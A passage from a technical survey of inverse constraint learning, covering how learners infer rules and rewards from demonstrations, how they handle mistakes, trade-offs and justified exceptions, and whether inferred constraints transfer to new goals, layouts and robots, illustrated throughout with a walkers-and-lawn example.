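Learning the reward and the constraint together leaves even more undetermined. Gaurav and colleagues note that many combinations of the two produce the same paths, so a learner would also need some reason to prefer one combination. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues describes three ways researchers have tried to learn both. One fits a separate reward and constraint to each segment of a demonstration, another fits one pair to whole demonstrations, and the third separates the reward for the task from a remainder that should apply to any task.

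Shah and colleagues assume that people share constraints but differ in their goals. Their method groups demonstrations by similar preferences, then learns a reward for each group and one set of constraints for everyone. If people in a hurry and people who love flowers all keep off the grass, a rule explains this better than a taste for flowers. Lindner and colleagues also pool demonstrations from people with different unknown goals. However, a preference that everyone shares would still look like a rule.

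### Habits and physical limits

A demonstrator may also avoid an action because they cannot perform it. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study people who control a robot through a limited interface. For example, one joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along several at once. Even skilled people therefore record slow movements in separate stages.

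In one simulation, the demonstrator travels from the top-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right and can move only up, down, left or right. The robot can also move diagonally. On a 9 by 9 grid, the demonstrator would need 16 moves and the robot only 8. A constraint learner that didn't account for the demonstrator's limits would infer that every shorter route breaks a rule. The simplest rule would be "never move diagonally", which correctly describes the demonstrator's controls but should not apply to the robot.

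Methods that look for higher-reward paths the demonstrator didn't take are particularly prone to mistaking the demonstrator's control limits for constraints. Chou and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that the learner knows those limits. Zhang and colleagues generate alternative actions anywhere in the robot's range, from −1 to 1. In a maze task, Li and colleagues restricted the demonstrator to a range of −0.1 to 0.1. If the reward in such a task favoured speed, a path that required harder acceleration than the demonstrator could produce would score higher, and Zhang and colleagues' method would label it unsafe.

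Li and colleagues learn a reward instead of constraints. The reward measures progress towards the goal and ignores which actions the demonstrator used. For places the demonstrator never visited, the method estimates progress by interpolating between more familiar points on the robot's own path. In the maze, the robot reached the goal in every test, always using actions outside the demonstrator's range. A real robot arm picked up an object in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100.

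One method assumes that only the controls limited the demonstrator, which is the opposite of what constraint inference assumes. If people avoided a diagonal route across a lawn out of courtesy, a robot using this method would attribute their detour to the controls and have no reason to avoid the lawn itself. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know what the demonstrator's controls allowed, or watch someone with better controls.

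A learner can also mistake a habit for a constraint. In the grid simulation, the demonstrator always went along the top row and down the right-hand column. When moves are limited to four directions, a 9 by 9 grid has 12,870 equally short routes between opposite corners. A maximum-entropy learner would give the demonstrator's route a probability below 1 in 12,870, so a few repetitions would look like overwhelming evidence that the rest of the grid was forbidden.

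### Assuming the reward and the fewest rules

Researchers usually deal with these ambiguities by assuming they know the reward, then choosing the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Chou and colleagues argue for assuming a known reward because, if a learner treats the constraint as a penalty in an unknown reward, it cannot tell whether a movement avoided the penalty or improved the rest of the reward.

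A learner that assumes the wrong reward can infer a false rule, as with the flower beds, or miss a real one. Suppose the direct path takes 4 steps and the route over the grass takes 8, but walkers enjoy the grass enough to offset 7 steps. Without a rule, 95% would choose the grass. If a rule keeps them all on the path, a learner that counts only steps has little evidence of the rule, because it already predicted that 98% would take the path.

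The learner must also know roughly how well the demonstrators optimise. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* and Chou and colleagues both allow demonstrations to fall short of the best permitted path by up to a set fraction. If a walker's route may be up to 20% longer than necessary, a 6-step detour proves that any route under 5 steps is forbidden, including the 4-step one across the lawn. If it may be up to 50% longer, the detour rules out only routes under 4 steps, so it doesn't show whether crossing the lawn is forbidden.

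Papadopoulos and Vouros explain the preference for the smallest set of constraints as a way to choose between sets that fit the demonstrations equally well. But the smallest set can be smaller than the real one. Banning one strip of grass from end to end would stop every crossing, just as banning the whole lawn would. If the pond is in the middle of the lawn, a ban on the grass explains why nobody falls in, so the learner never adds a separate rule about the pond. A gardening robot allowed to cross the grass would then have no rule keeping it out of the water.

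What counts as small also depends on the candidate constraints. "Keep off the grass" is one rule if the learner has a feature for grass, but dozens if it can forbid only one cell at a time. The fifth view has an advantage here, because a person who reads "keep off this strip" can guess that the rule covers the rest of the lawn.

Chou and colleagues also tried favouring solutions in which neighbouring cells are either both forbidden or both allowed. With this preference, their method recovered a U-shaped obstacle exactly in one simulation, but they note that it no longer guarantees that every cell marked as forbidden is actually forbidden.

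### All the costs that fit an expert

Another response is to describe the ambiguity precisely instead of adding assumptions until one answer remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) does this for rewards, and Yue, Li and Liu apply a similar idea to constraints. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is the best one under it. Of the feasible cost functions, they keep those that make the fewest actions costlier than the expert's behaviour.

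Their result compares the expert with an agent that takes action a once in state s and then follows the expert's policy. Let G(s, a) be the extra reward from this change and K(s, a) the extra cost. A cost function belongs to the set if and only if, for every state and action:

- K(s, a) = 0 if the expert sometimes takes the action
- K(s, a) > 0 if the expert never takes it and G(s, a) > 0
- K(s, a) ≤ 0 if the expert never takes it and G(s, a) ≤ 0

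The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, a known reward and an optimal expert. It also requires either a hard constraint or an expert who always chooses the same action in the same state.

Crossing the lawn saves two steps (G = 2), so if all the walkers go round, crossing must carry an extra penalty. A 10-step route is four steps longer than going round (G = −4), so its length is enough to explain why nobody takes it.

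The paper also claims informally that a route with the same reward as the expert's must break a rule if the two routes don't overlap. The formal result puts routes with equal reward in the third group, where a route need not break a rule. The formal version is safer, because an expert with two equally good routes may take one out of habit.

Yue, Li and Liu also give a formula for every cost in the set:

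c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) G(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s) is the expert's expected future cost from state s, and ζ is a weight that the demonstrations do not determine. The last two terms have the same form as the free part of the reward in Cao and colleagues' formula. For a hard constraint, V is zero everywhere, so the cost of crossing is 2ζ, where ζ can be any positive number.

This result helps the first view, because a budget of zero rules out any positive cost, however small. Given the known reward and the preference for few constraints, the expert's policy determines exactly which actions are forbidden. The result is less helpful for the second view, because predicting when people will break a rule requires knowing the size of the cost.

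In practice, the learner has to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy by exploring. With high probability, the error in each estimated cost is at most

σ √( ℓ / 2N )

where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, and ℓ grows only with the logarithm of N. Four times as many visits therefore roughly halve the bound on the error. The factor σ is larger when breaking a rule gains very little, so a rule that prevents a saving of two steps is easier to detect than one that prevents a saving of a tenth of a step.

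Yue, Li and Liu propose two exploration strategies. The first, BEAR, explores where the possible error is largest. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a small adjustment to σ, it needs at most about σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted error in total cost. The second, PCSE, considers only policies that might still be optimal. It needed the fewest samples of the six strategies tested on the four grids.

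Exploration makes the learner's estimate of the set more accurate but does not change the size of the true set. Even with perfect knowledge of the garden and the walkers' policy, ζ would remain free and the pond behind the house unexplained.

### Known constraints and an unknown reward

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and must infer the reward. This matters for constraint inference because many nominal rewards come from watching people, who may already be following other rules.

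Cao and colleagues' formula, which has no constraints, leaves one number per state free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this a state-dependent potential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that constraints add further freedom. If some policy satisfies all the constraints, with room to spare on each budget, the rewards that explain the expert are exactly

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] + Σ ξᵢ cᵢ(s, a)

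where β sets how much the agent randomises, η(s) is the free number for state s, and cᵢ is the cost function of constraint i. Each ξᵢ can be any number from zero upwards if the expert has used up that budget, and must be zero otherwise.

Their two-action example can be restated for the lawn. Crossing is worth 2 more than going round, so 88% of walkers would cross if they were free to choose. A rule limits crossings to 75% of trips, so only 75% cross. A learner that ignores the rule infers that crossing is worth only ln 3, or about 1.1, more than going round. If the learner knows the rule, it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because the rule would hold crossings at 75% whether the true difference was 2 or 200.

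This is a problem for the third view. Subtracting a penalty of 0.9 from the true gap of 2 reproduces the walkers' behaviour exactly, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a penalty always exists for agents whose preference for randomness makes the best policy unique. But if the rule no longer applies, a learner that has merged the reward and the penalty still predicts that 75% will cross, when 88% will.

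Another theorem states when a learned reward is safe to reuse. In addition to the earlier condition, it requires that the expert is optimal for one of the rewards the learner considers, and that the agent's preference for randomness makes the best policy unique and keeps every action in use. Then all the inferred rewards lead to the same behaviour under any budgets and any small change in the dynamics if and only if

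every inferred reward = the expert's reward + a constant

If the learner considers every possible reward and the task has more than one state, this never holds.

The learner can meet the condition by restricting what the reward may depend on. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, collected in a matrix Φ. A second matrix Ξ contains the changes that behaviour cannot reveal, which are the free numbers for each state and the cost functions. The learner recovers the reward exactly if

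rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

This condition requires that no combination of reward features equal a combination of those hidden changes. The two-action lawn example fails it whatever features we choose, because any reward there is a combination of a constant and the cost of crossing.

They tested this on a 6 by 6 grid with two restricted areas, learning from the expert's exact behaviour. One learner allowed rewards only in the 20 cells around the edge, which satisfies the rank condition. Another allowed them in all 36 cells, which does not. The table shows how far the resulting behaviour differed from the expert's, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum:

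| Reward allowed in | Learner's treatment of constraints | Same limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cells | Included | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All cells | Included | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Edge cells | Ignored | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| All cells | Ignored | 0.009 | 0.28 |

A good fit can be misleading. The learner in the last row matched the expert to within 0.009 under the original limits, but had the largest error once those limits were removed.

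The successful learner had an advantage because the true reward was at the edge of the grid. A false restriction would have given a unique but wrong answer. The fifth view has the same risk because it relies on a limited vocabulary to narrow down the possible rules. Checking the rank condition also requires knowing the dynamics and the constraints, but constraint inference starts without the constraints.

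### Testing whether there are enough demonstrations

An engineer can't use any of these theorems to determine whether 100 recordings are enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian and colleagues (2024), offers a practical test. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method searches for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

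For each path, the method considers the share of people who would judge it safe. It represents its uncertainty about this share with a beta distribution, which behaves like a count of votes for and against. A neural network compares the path with each demonstration and adds a fraction of a vote to each side. The method then uses a cautious estimate φ*, chosen so that

P(true share ≥ φ*) ≥ requested confidence

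At 90% confidence, φ* is 0.63 for a path with four votes for and none against, and 0.98 for a path with 99 votes for and none against. At 99% confidence, φ* for the path with four votes falls to 0.40. The constraint therefore becomes looser as demonstrations accumulate and stricter as the user asks for more confidence.

To decide whether there are enough demonstrations, the user also sets a minimum reward:

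1. Infer a constraint at the requested confidence.
2. Train the best policy that satisfies it.
3. If the policy earns the minimum reward, stop. Otherwise, collect more demonstrations and repeat.

The minimum reward is needed because a rule that forbids everything is always at least as strict as the true one. "Enough" therefore means enough to do the task well under a cautious rule, which may take far fewer demonstrations than identifying the true rule. This standard suits the part of the fourth view that permits only behaviour with good evidence of safety, but not Chou and colleagues' approach, in which a place counts as forbidden only when the demonstrations prove it is.

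Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 repetitions. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum. For the walker at 80% confidence, the rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with more demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

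These results show that the setting can be used to adjust caution, but they do not directly test the stated confidence. A 70% chance that a constraint is strict enough does not mean that at most 30% of episodes will have a violation. If the constraint were slightly too loose, a policy could break the true rule in every episode. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee zero violations.

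The method also assumes that the reward is known and that demonstrators never make mistakes, so the confidence it reports reflects only the uncertainty that comes from having few demonstrations. Recording another thousand people walking around the lawn would add evidence that people take the path, but would not show whether they were obeying a rule or admiring the flowers.

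## What a broken rule means: mistake, price or justified exception

Suppose one walker in ten crosses the lawn. The recording shows where the walker went but not why. The walker may have been daydreaming and missed the path, or may have known the rule and decided that saving two steps was worth breaking it. The walker may also have run to help someone who had collapsed on the far side, which most people would say was right. A learner should ignore a mistake, but a deliberate shortcut is evidence of how much the rule matters relative to the goal, and a justified crossing is evidence that the rule has an exception.

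We cannot tell a mistake from a price by watching ten ordinary trips. If walkers forget the rule on a tenth of trips, one in ten will cross, and the penalty of 4.2 from the earlier lawn example predicts the same rate. The two explanations predict different rates only when the stakes change. If each step matters three times as much to walkers, the penalty predicts that 86% will cross, whereas mistakes should stay near 10% unless hurrying also makes people careless. If only an emergency justifies crossing, a walker who is late for lunch should still go round, but nearly everyone should cross to reach a person who has collapsed.

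### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rejects a rule after a single violation. Assuming that demonstrators slip with some probability fixes this only if slips are fairly rare. Suppose a learner compares two explanations of ten trips: there is no rule, or there is a rule that walkers break at the observed rate. If walkers cross on two of the trips, the data are about 210,000 times more likely with the rule than without it. With five crossings the factor is 77, and with eight it is only 1.3. Eight in ten is close to the rate without a rule, since 88% of walkers would then cross under the maximum-entropy model.

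Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their 2022 benchmark of simulated robots. They made the trained expert agents take some random actions during the demonstrations, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings broke the true rule in at least one step. On the half-cheetah, more violations in the demonstrations led to more violations by the learner and lower rewards. The performance of the adversarial method and the plain classifier declined most. The neural maximum-entropy method was the most robust of the four, but its performance also dropped significantly at 80%.

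Hugessen and colleagues repeated the half-cheetah test in 2024 with the same recordings and found that their simpler method, which learns a penalty without a Lagrange multiplier, was no more fragile than the neural maximum-entropy method. It earned more reward on average at all three levels, but the difference was statistically significant only when 20% of the recordings contained violations. Both methods kept their violation rates near zero, even at 80%. The adversarial method earned no reward before its first violation at any level.

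Those near-zero rates are hard to reconcile with the original benchmark, where the neural maximum-entropy method broke the rule in 40% of episodes on the same robot after learning from clean demonstrations, even though Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark's own code and settings for that method. This may be partly because they summarised five runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a failed run could have little effect on the average.

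Random actions are also a poor substitute for people who break rules. Random errors can happen anywhere, so a method that averages over many recordings can mostly ignore them. People tend to break rules where they gain from it, so their violations would cluster on the shortcut the rule forbids, which is where the learner needs evidence of the rule. None of these tests included such violations.

### Ranked demonstrations

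Violations become much more useful if someone points them out. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, assume that a user sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner then looks for penalties that would explain the sorting. For a demonstration A in a better group than B, the model says

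P(A ranks above B) = exp(R(A) − m) / ( exp(R(A) − m) + exp(R(B)) )

where R is the average reward per step, including penalties, and m is a margin that depends on how far apart the two groups are. If R(A) exceeds R(B) by 2 and the margin is zero, the probability is 88%. With a margin of 2 it falls to 50%, and the learner has to widen the gap to 4 to get back to 88%. A large margin between "bad" and "very bad" therefore pushes up the penalty for the worst violations.

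Each feature of the situation has a penalty and a yes-or-no marker for whether it is a constraint. The algorithm changes one marker or penalty at random and keeps the change if it makes the ranking more likely. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the ranking less likely, to avoid getting stuck. Because it doesn't need to train a policy during the search, it is about six or seven times faster than Gaurav and colleagues' average-budget method on the two simulated robots that Papadimitriou and Brown tried.

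In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal past two forbidden regions, one with a penalty of 10 and the other with a penalty of 100. From 60 demonstrations in each group, the algorithm identified both constraints without margins. But it estimated the larger penalty well only after the researchers told it that the margin between "bad" and "very bad" was about four times the margin between "good" and "bad". That ratio matched the true rewards, and a real user's estimate would probably be less accurate.

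Each robot had a single limit on how far forward it could go, 8 units for the half-cheetah and 10 for the ant. Papadimitriou and Brown report mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20 for their estimates of these limits, which correspond to errors of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 units. The average-budget method was off by about 8 and 10 units, so its estimates were close to where the robots started. But the comparison was uneven, because the new method received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations with labels, while the older one received 200 supposedly good demonstrations, some of which broke the rule. The result is therefore better evidence for labelling violations than for the algorithm. All the demonstrations came from trained policies.

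Ranking can also mislead a learner when a violation was justified. A sensible user would put a trip to hospital with an injured passenger in the "good" group, even though the driver broke the speed limit. If the recording includes the car's speed but not the injured passenger, the learner will treat the trip as evidence that speeding is acceptable.

### Switching between a goal and a rule

If demonstrators break a rule because the goal is worth more to them, an agent that learns from them has to make a similar trade-off. It can add a learned penalty to the reward and train one policy on the total. Or it can train two policies, one for the goal and one for the rule, and decide at each moment which to use.

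In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) built an agent of the second kind for Pac-Man. The player collects dots worth 10 points each while avoiding ghosts. Eating a capsule briefly makes the ghosts vulnerable, and each one eaten then earns 200 points. The hidden rule was not to eat ghosts. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a large penalty for eating ghosts from 100 demonstrations. These came from a trained policy that made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

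The goal policy scored 1,676 points per game on average. The rule policy scored 1,269 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. A third component, a contextual bandit, chose between them at every step. A contextual bandit is a learner that picks one of several options according to the current situation and improves its choices by observing the payoffs. Here it looked at only one fact, the distance to the nearest vulnerable ghost, and the payoff was

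w × (rule reward now and later) + (1 − w) × (game reward now and later)

where w is the weight on the rule. For moderate values of w, the agent learned a sensible pattern. It used the goal policy while no ghost was vulnerable, since it could not break the rule then, and switched to the rule policy as soon as one was. An observer can see which policy is in control at each step, which is the main attraction of the design.

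The agent ate many ghosts with w at 0.215 or below and almost none with w above 0.22. We should expect such a sharp change if every violation earns the same points and carries the same penalty, because either all violations are worthwhile or none are. By contrast, a person who breaks a speed limit only for emergencies faces stakes that vary from trip to trip. The designer also had to choose w by hand, and Noothigattu and colleagues left learning it from demonstrations for future work.

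### Asking people for the price

MORAL, short for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, finds the weights by asking. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine rewards instead of policies. The method first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator and then works in rounds:

1. Train the agent on a weighted sum of these rewards, plus a hand-written reward for its main task if there is one.
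2. Show an expert two of the agent's recent paths and ask which is better.
3. Update the probabilities of the possible weights, and repeat with their new average.

The method chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the possible weights. In an emergency task on a small grid, the main reward was for time spent at a fire extinguisher, and 50 demonstrations showed an agent escorting lost people to safety. The simulated expert always preferred saving more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.8 people out of 6 and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. With an earlier method that learned only from comparisons, the agent saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 questions. The earlier method had no access to the demonstrations or the hand-written reward, which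 probably explains much of the difference.

In another experiment, by Peschl and colleagues, an agent broke a rule in exchange for other reward only when one of its rewards ignored the rule. The agent was trained on rewards from two demonstrators, one who helped people and one who cleaned tiles, both of whom avoided breaking vases. During training, a simulated expert gave perverse answers, always preferring the path on which more vases broke. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both rewards penalised breakage and their weights could not be negative, so no answers could reverse the rule. But when the agent also had a reward for delivering parcels, which ignored vases, it broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased.

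Asking people has an advantage over watching them, because nobody has to break a rule to reveal what breaking it is worth. However, the answers in these experiments came from a formula. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the requested balance. They acknowledge that people's answers would probably be less consistent than the simulated ones.

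### Attention that moves between goal and rule

A fixed weight is convenient, but psychologists have found that people do not always choose as if they were adding up weighted scores. Glazier and colleagues therefore combined their learned penalties with multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model that treats a choice as a short deliberation. At each moment the decision-maker attends to one consideration, here either the goal or the rule, and attention switches between them at random with set probabilities. An option gains preference if it beats the average of the other options on the current consideration, and loses preference if it falls short:

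new preference = S × old preference + current advantage

The matrix S makes old preferences fade a little and lets each option suppress similar ones. Deliberation ends after a set number of moments or when one option's preference reaches a threshold.

Their example has three actions, which we can restate for the lawn. Each score is the probability that a policy devoted to the goal or the rule would choose the action:

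| Action | Score for the goal | Score for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Go round | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Cut the corner | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cross | 1/2 | 1/6 |

People tend to choose the middle option in situations like this, which psychologists call the compromise effect. A weighted average cannot reproduce this tendency. If the rule has weight w, going round scores 1/6 + w/3, crossing scores 1/2 − w/3, and cutting the corner always scores 1/3. The scores for going round and crossing add up to 2/3, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. Cutting the corner can therefore tie with the other two options when w is 1/2, but it can never beat both.

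Glazier and colleagues state that decision field theory can make cutting the corner, the middle action, the favourite when attention is on the goal 55% of the time and on the rule 45%, but their equations do not give that result for these scores. While attention is on the goal, crossing has an advantage of 1/2 − (1/6 + 1/3)/2 = 1/4, going round has −1/4, and cutting the corner has 0. When attention moves to the rule, crossing and going round swap values and cutting the corner stays at 0. The suppression from the other two actions cancels out because their preferences are equal and opposite, so one of them is always ahead of cutting the corner, except in an exact tie.

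The compromise can win if each comparison also includes random noise and both the noise and the suppression are strong enough. Whenever this middle option gets ahead, it suppresses both of its neighbours, but when it falls behind, the neighbours split the remaining choices. Glazier and colleagues also prove that the theory can produce any choice probabilities if it has as many considerations as actions. That supports their claim that the theory is more flexible than a weighted average, although the considerations in such a model no longer stand for a goal and a rule.

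Glazier and colleagues then compared ways of combining policies on 100 random grids. The 200 demonstrations for each grid came from a planner given the true penalties, not from people. They learned the penalties from these demonstrations, computed one policy that ignored the penalties and one that included them, and varied the weight on the second policy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Across the range of weights, decision field theory gave shorter paths, lower penalties and fewer violations than weighted averaging. It also stayed closer to the demonstrations, especially when the second policy had a large weight.

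Much of this advantage may have little to do with psychology. Weighted averaging draws each action at random from the averaged probabilities, so it sometimes picks a poor one. Deliberation accumulates preference before choosing, which usually filters out poor actions. When all the weight is on one policy, decision field theory always takes that policy's best action, while weighted averaging still chooses at random. The test also could not show that the trade-offs were human-like. A psychological model was used because people depart from rational choice, but the demonstrator here was an optimiser, so staying close to its paths is a sign of good planning.

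### Judgements about jumping a queue

An exception differs from a price because it depends on the reason for breaking the rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied this using the familiar rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, and there were 25 scenarios in total. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped a soup spoon and needed another, one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted to order a sandwich.

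Participants said whether it was acceptable to jump the queue in each case. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how much the jump would help or harm the person jumping, people at different points in the queue and the queue as a whole, and said how people would fare if everyone in that situation jumped. Half the participants gave the ratings first and half judged acceptability first, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

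Approval fell by degrees as the expected harm rose, and of all the ratings, the one for what would happen if everyone did the same had the strongest correlation with approval. This pattern does not fit a blanket rule against jumping, which would have led to low approval everywhere. Nor does it fit a slightly subtler rule, that people may go to the front if they do not want the queue's main service, which would have split the scenarios neatly into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

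Crossing the lawn once does almost no damage, so a penalty based on that harm would be close to zero. But the grass would die if everyone who wanted to save two steps crossed, while it would be fine if only people running to help someone did. Asking "what if everyone did that?" therefore shows both why the rule exists and when an exception is justified, without anyone having to list emergencies in advance.

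Awad and colleagues also found that ratings of the benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence on the judgements, while ratings of the effects on others did. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed price, under which a violation becomes reasonable once the violator gains enough from it. But the test seems to have compared people who rated the same scenario differently, so it does not rule out that the diabetic's need for sugar counted for more than another customer's wish for a sandwich. The study also measured what people find acceptable, not what they do. Someone may jump a queue for selfish reasons and still think it wrong, so a price could describe behaviour well even if it describes people's standards badly.

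People judged queue-jumping at the airport differently from queue-jumping at the other two places. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people sometimes apply a rule to a place without weighing the consequences. This evidence is weaker, because they compared four scenarios from each place and the reasons for jumping the queue were not the same.

Their model has three layers. Facts about the scenario, such as the place and the reason, determine estimates of who gains and who loses, and these estimates determine the judgement. The facts can also affect the judgement directly, which represents following a rule without much thought. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Loreggia, 2024), the journal version of the study, finds that a model of this type predicts the participants' judgements more accurately than standard machine-learning methods. Levine et al. (2024) describe a related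 way of judging exceptions, in which people imagine what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. For example, a colleague who would happily lend you some coffee has in effect agreed to let you take it. Levine et al. suggest that people apply this test to written rules, such as those in a workplace, and unwritten ones, such as keeping promises.

A constraint learner could represent exceptions by letting the penalty depend on the situation. The penalty for crossing the lawn might be 4.2 normally and zero when someone needs help. To learn this, the learner needs recordings that include emergencies and a feature that identifies them. If one trip in a thousand is an emergency, 100 recordings have less than a 10% chance of containing one. A learner could instead estimate, as the participants did, who is harmed and what would happen if everyone did the same, and apply those estimates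 to new cases. None of the constraint inference methods above does this. NormGym does not test for it either, because it marks every violation as wrong whatever the reason.

### Where the demonstrations came from

Whether a violation is a mistake, a price or a justified exception is a question about people, but most researchers test their methods on machine-generated demonstrations. The table covers twelve studies of constraint inference and closely related methods, and is not a complete survey.

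| Study | Source of the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, 2018 | People steering a simulated car, in one experiment |
| Scobee and Sastry, 2019 | 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle, in one experiment |
| Gaurav and colleagues, 2022 | About 100 recordings of motorway drivers, in one experiment |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026 | 160 human demonstrations of four simulated tasks |
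| Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018 | A trained policy with 3% random moves |
| Glazier and colleagues, 2021 | A planner |
| McPherson and colleagues, 2021 | A simulated agent |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | Trained agents, with recorded human traffic around them on the highway |
| Peschl and colleagues, 2022 | Trained agents |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2023 | Computer-generated behaviour |
| Hugessen and colleagues, 2024 | The 2022 benchmark's trained agents |
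| Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024 | Trained policies |

Only four of the twelve used human demonstrations, and those contain little information about why people break rules. Chou and colleagues' drivers and Scobee and Sastry's volunteers were avoiding physical obstacles, and Papadopoulos and Vouros's demonstrators broke no rules. The motorway drivers may have broken some of their own rules, but the recordings do not show whether they were careless, in a hurry or making way for an ambulance.

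The queue study has the opposite gap, since it collected people's judgements about reasons but didn't record what they do in a queue. To separate a mistake from a price, researchers would need to record the same people facing the same rule with different amounts at stake. To identify justified exceptions, they would also need to vary the reason for breaking the rule while keeping the benefit to the rule-breaker the same.

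## Whether inferred constraints hold in new situations

An engineer who infers a constraint usually wants to use it somewhere the recordings do not cover. Suppose a robot has learned from the walkers to keep off the lawn. Five things can then change:

- The goal changes if the robot has to reach the greenhouse instead of the door.
- The layout changes if the robot moves to another garden, where the grass is in a different place.
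- The body changes if the next robot is a heavy cart with wheels.
- The dynamics change if rain makes the path slippery. A new body also changes the dynamics, but it can bring different sensors and different actions too.
- The context changes if the rule existed to protect young grass, and the grass has since grown.

A constraint stays correct when the goal, layout, robot's body or dynamics change, so the robot only needs to have stored it in a form that still works. A change of context, however, can make the constraint itself wrong.

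In most experiments so far, researchers kept the inferred constraint and trained a new policy for the new setting. A violation in the new setting can therefore come from a faulty constraint or from a policy that failed to satisfy a good one.

### New goals and layouts

The mildest test of a constraint in a new situation changes only the starting point. Zhang and colleagues did this in four simulated mazes. They turned each learned constraint into a map of permitted cells, planned a route to the goal from each of 20 starting points, and had a simple controller follow the route. With constraints from Counterfactual KKT, the controller spent between 4% and 9% of its time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method, ICSDICE. Some of these violations happened because the controller cut corners, which put it in forbidden areas for up to 6% of its steps even when the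 planner knew the true walls. The walls stayed in the same places throughout, so a learner that had only memorised their locations would also have passed the test.

In 2022, Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one random grid, then generated a second grid of the same size with new positions for the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the penalised cells. Two learners each received 50 demonstrations on the second grid. One began with the penalties from the first grid, and the other began from scratch. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the learner that started with the earlier penalties improved faster, matched the new demonstrations more closely and earned more reward.

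This result shows that old penalties speed up learning, but not that they would be enough without new demonstrations. The learner that started with the old penalties had also used 100 demonstrations in total, while the other had used 50, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. Whether a penalty still applies on a new grid also depends on the kind of feature it penalises. A penalty on blue squares or diagonal moves makes sense on both grids, but a penalty on one particular cell becomes an error once the penalised cells have moved. The new demonstrations gave the learner a chance to correct such errors.

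When only the reward changes, explicit costs have held up better than penalties merged into the reward, as Yue and colleagues found.

### Separating the rule from the task

A learner can also apply too much of what it inferred to a new situation. If every recorded walker was heading for the door, a penalty for moving away from the door would fit the recordings just as well as a penalty for stepping on the grass. A robot that kept both penalties would have trouble moving away from the door to reach the greenhouse.

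Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove this leftover part of the old task. Their method, transferable constraint learning, does not need to know the demonstrator's reward. It learns a total reward from the demonstrations and splits it in two:

total reward = task reward + residual

A person first lists the features that the task reward may depend on, such as the distance to the goal. The algorithm then looks for the task reward whose policy comes closest to the demonstrator's, so that these features explain as much of the behaviour as possible. The method treats whatever remains, called the residual, as a constraint. For a new task, the user supplies a new task reward and keeps the residual as a cost. The cost of each step may not exceed the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, although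 training enforces this limit only on average.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using 32 demonstrations per task from a trained policy. In one, a tray had to carry an object without letting it tilt by more than 15°. In another, an agent had to follow a curved wall, staying 0.10 to 0.15 units from it. In the third, an agent had to wipe a curved surface while pressing hard enough.

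The tray demonstrations all used a bar-shaped object. For testing, Jang and colleagues generated 6,000 tray settings with three types of object. Half had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and the rest had random ones. The wall and wiping tests each used 100 new random curves. Transferable constraint learning had the lowest violation rate in all the new environments. In the tray task, it succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials. With unfamiliar objects, it outperformed the next best method, Anwar and colleagues' neural method, by up to 72%. The neural method and Gaurav and colleagues' average-budget method performed adequately with familiar start and goal positions, but their success rates fell sharply when the object changed.

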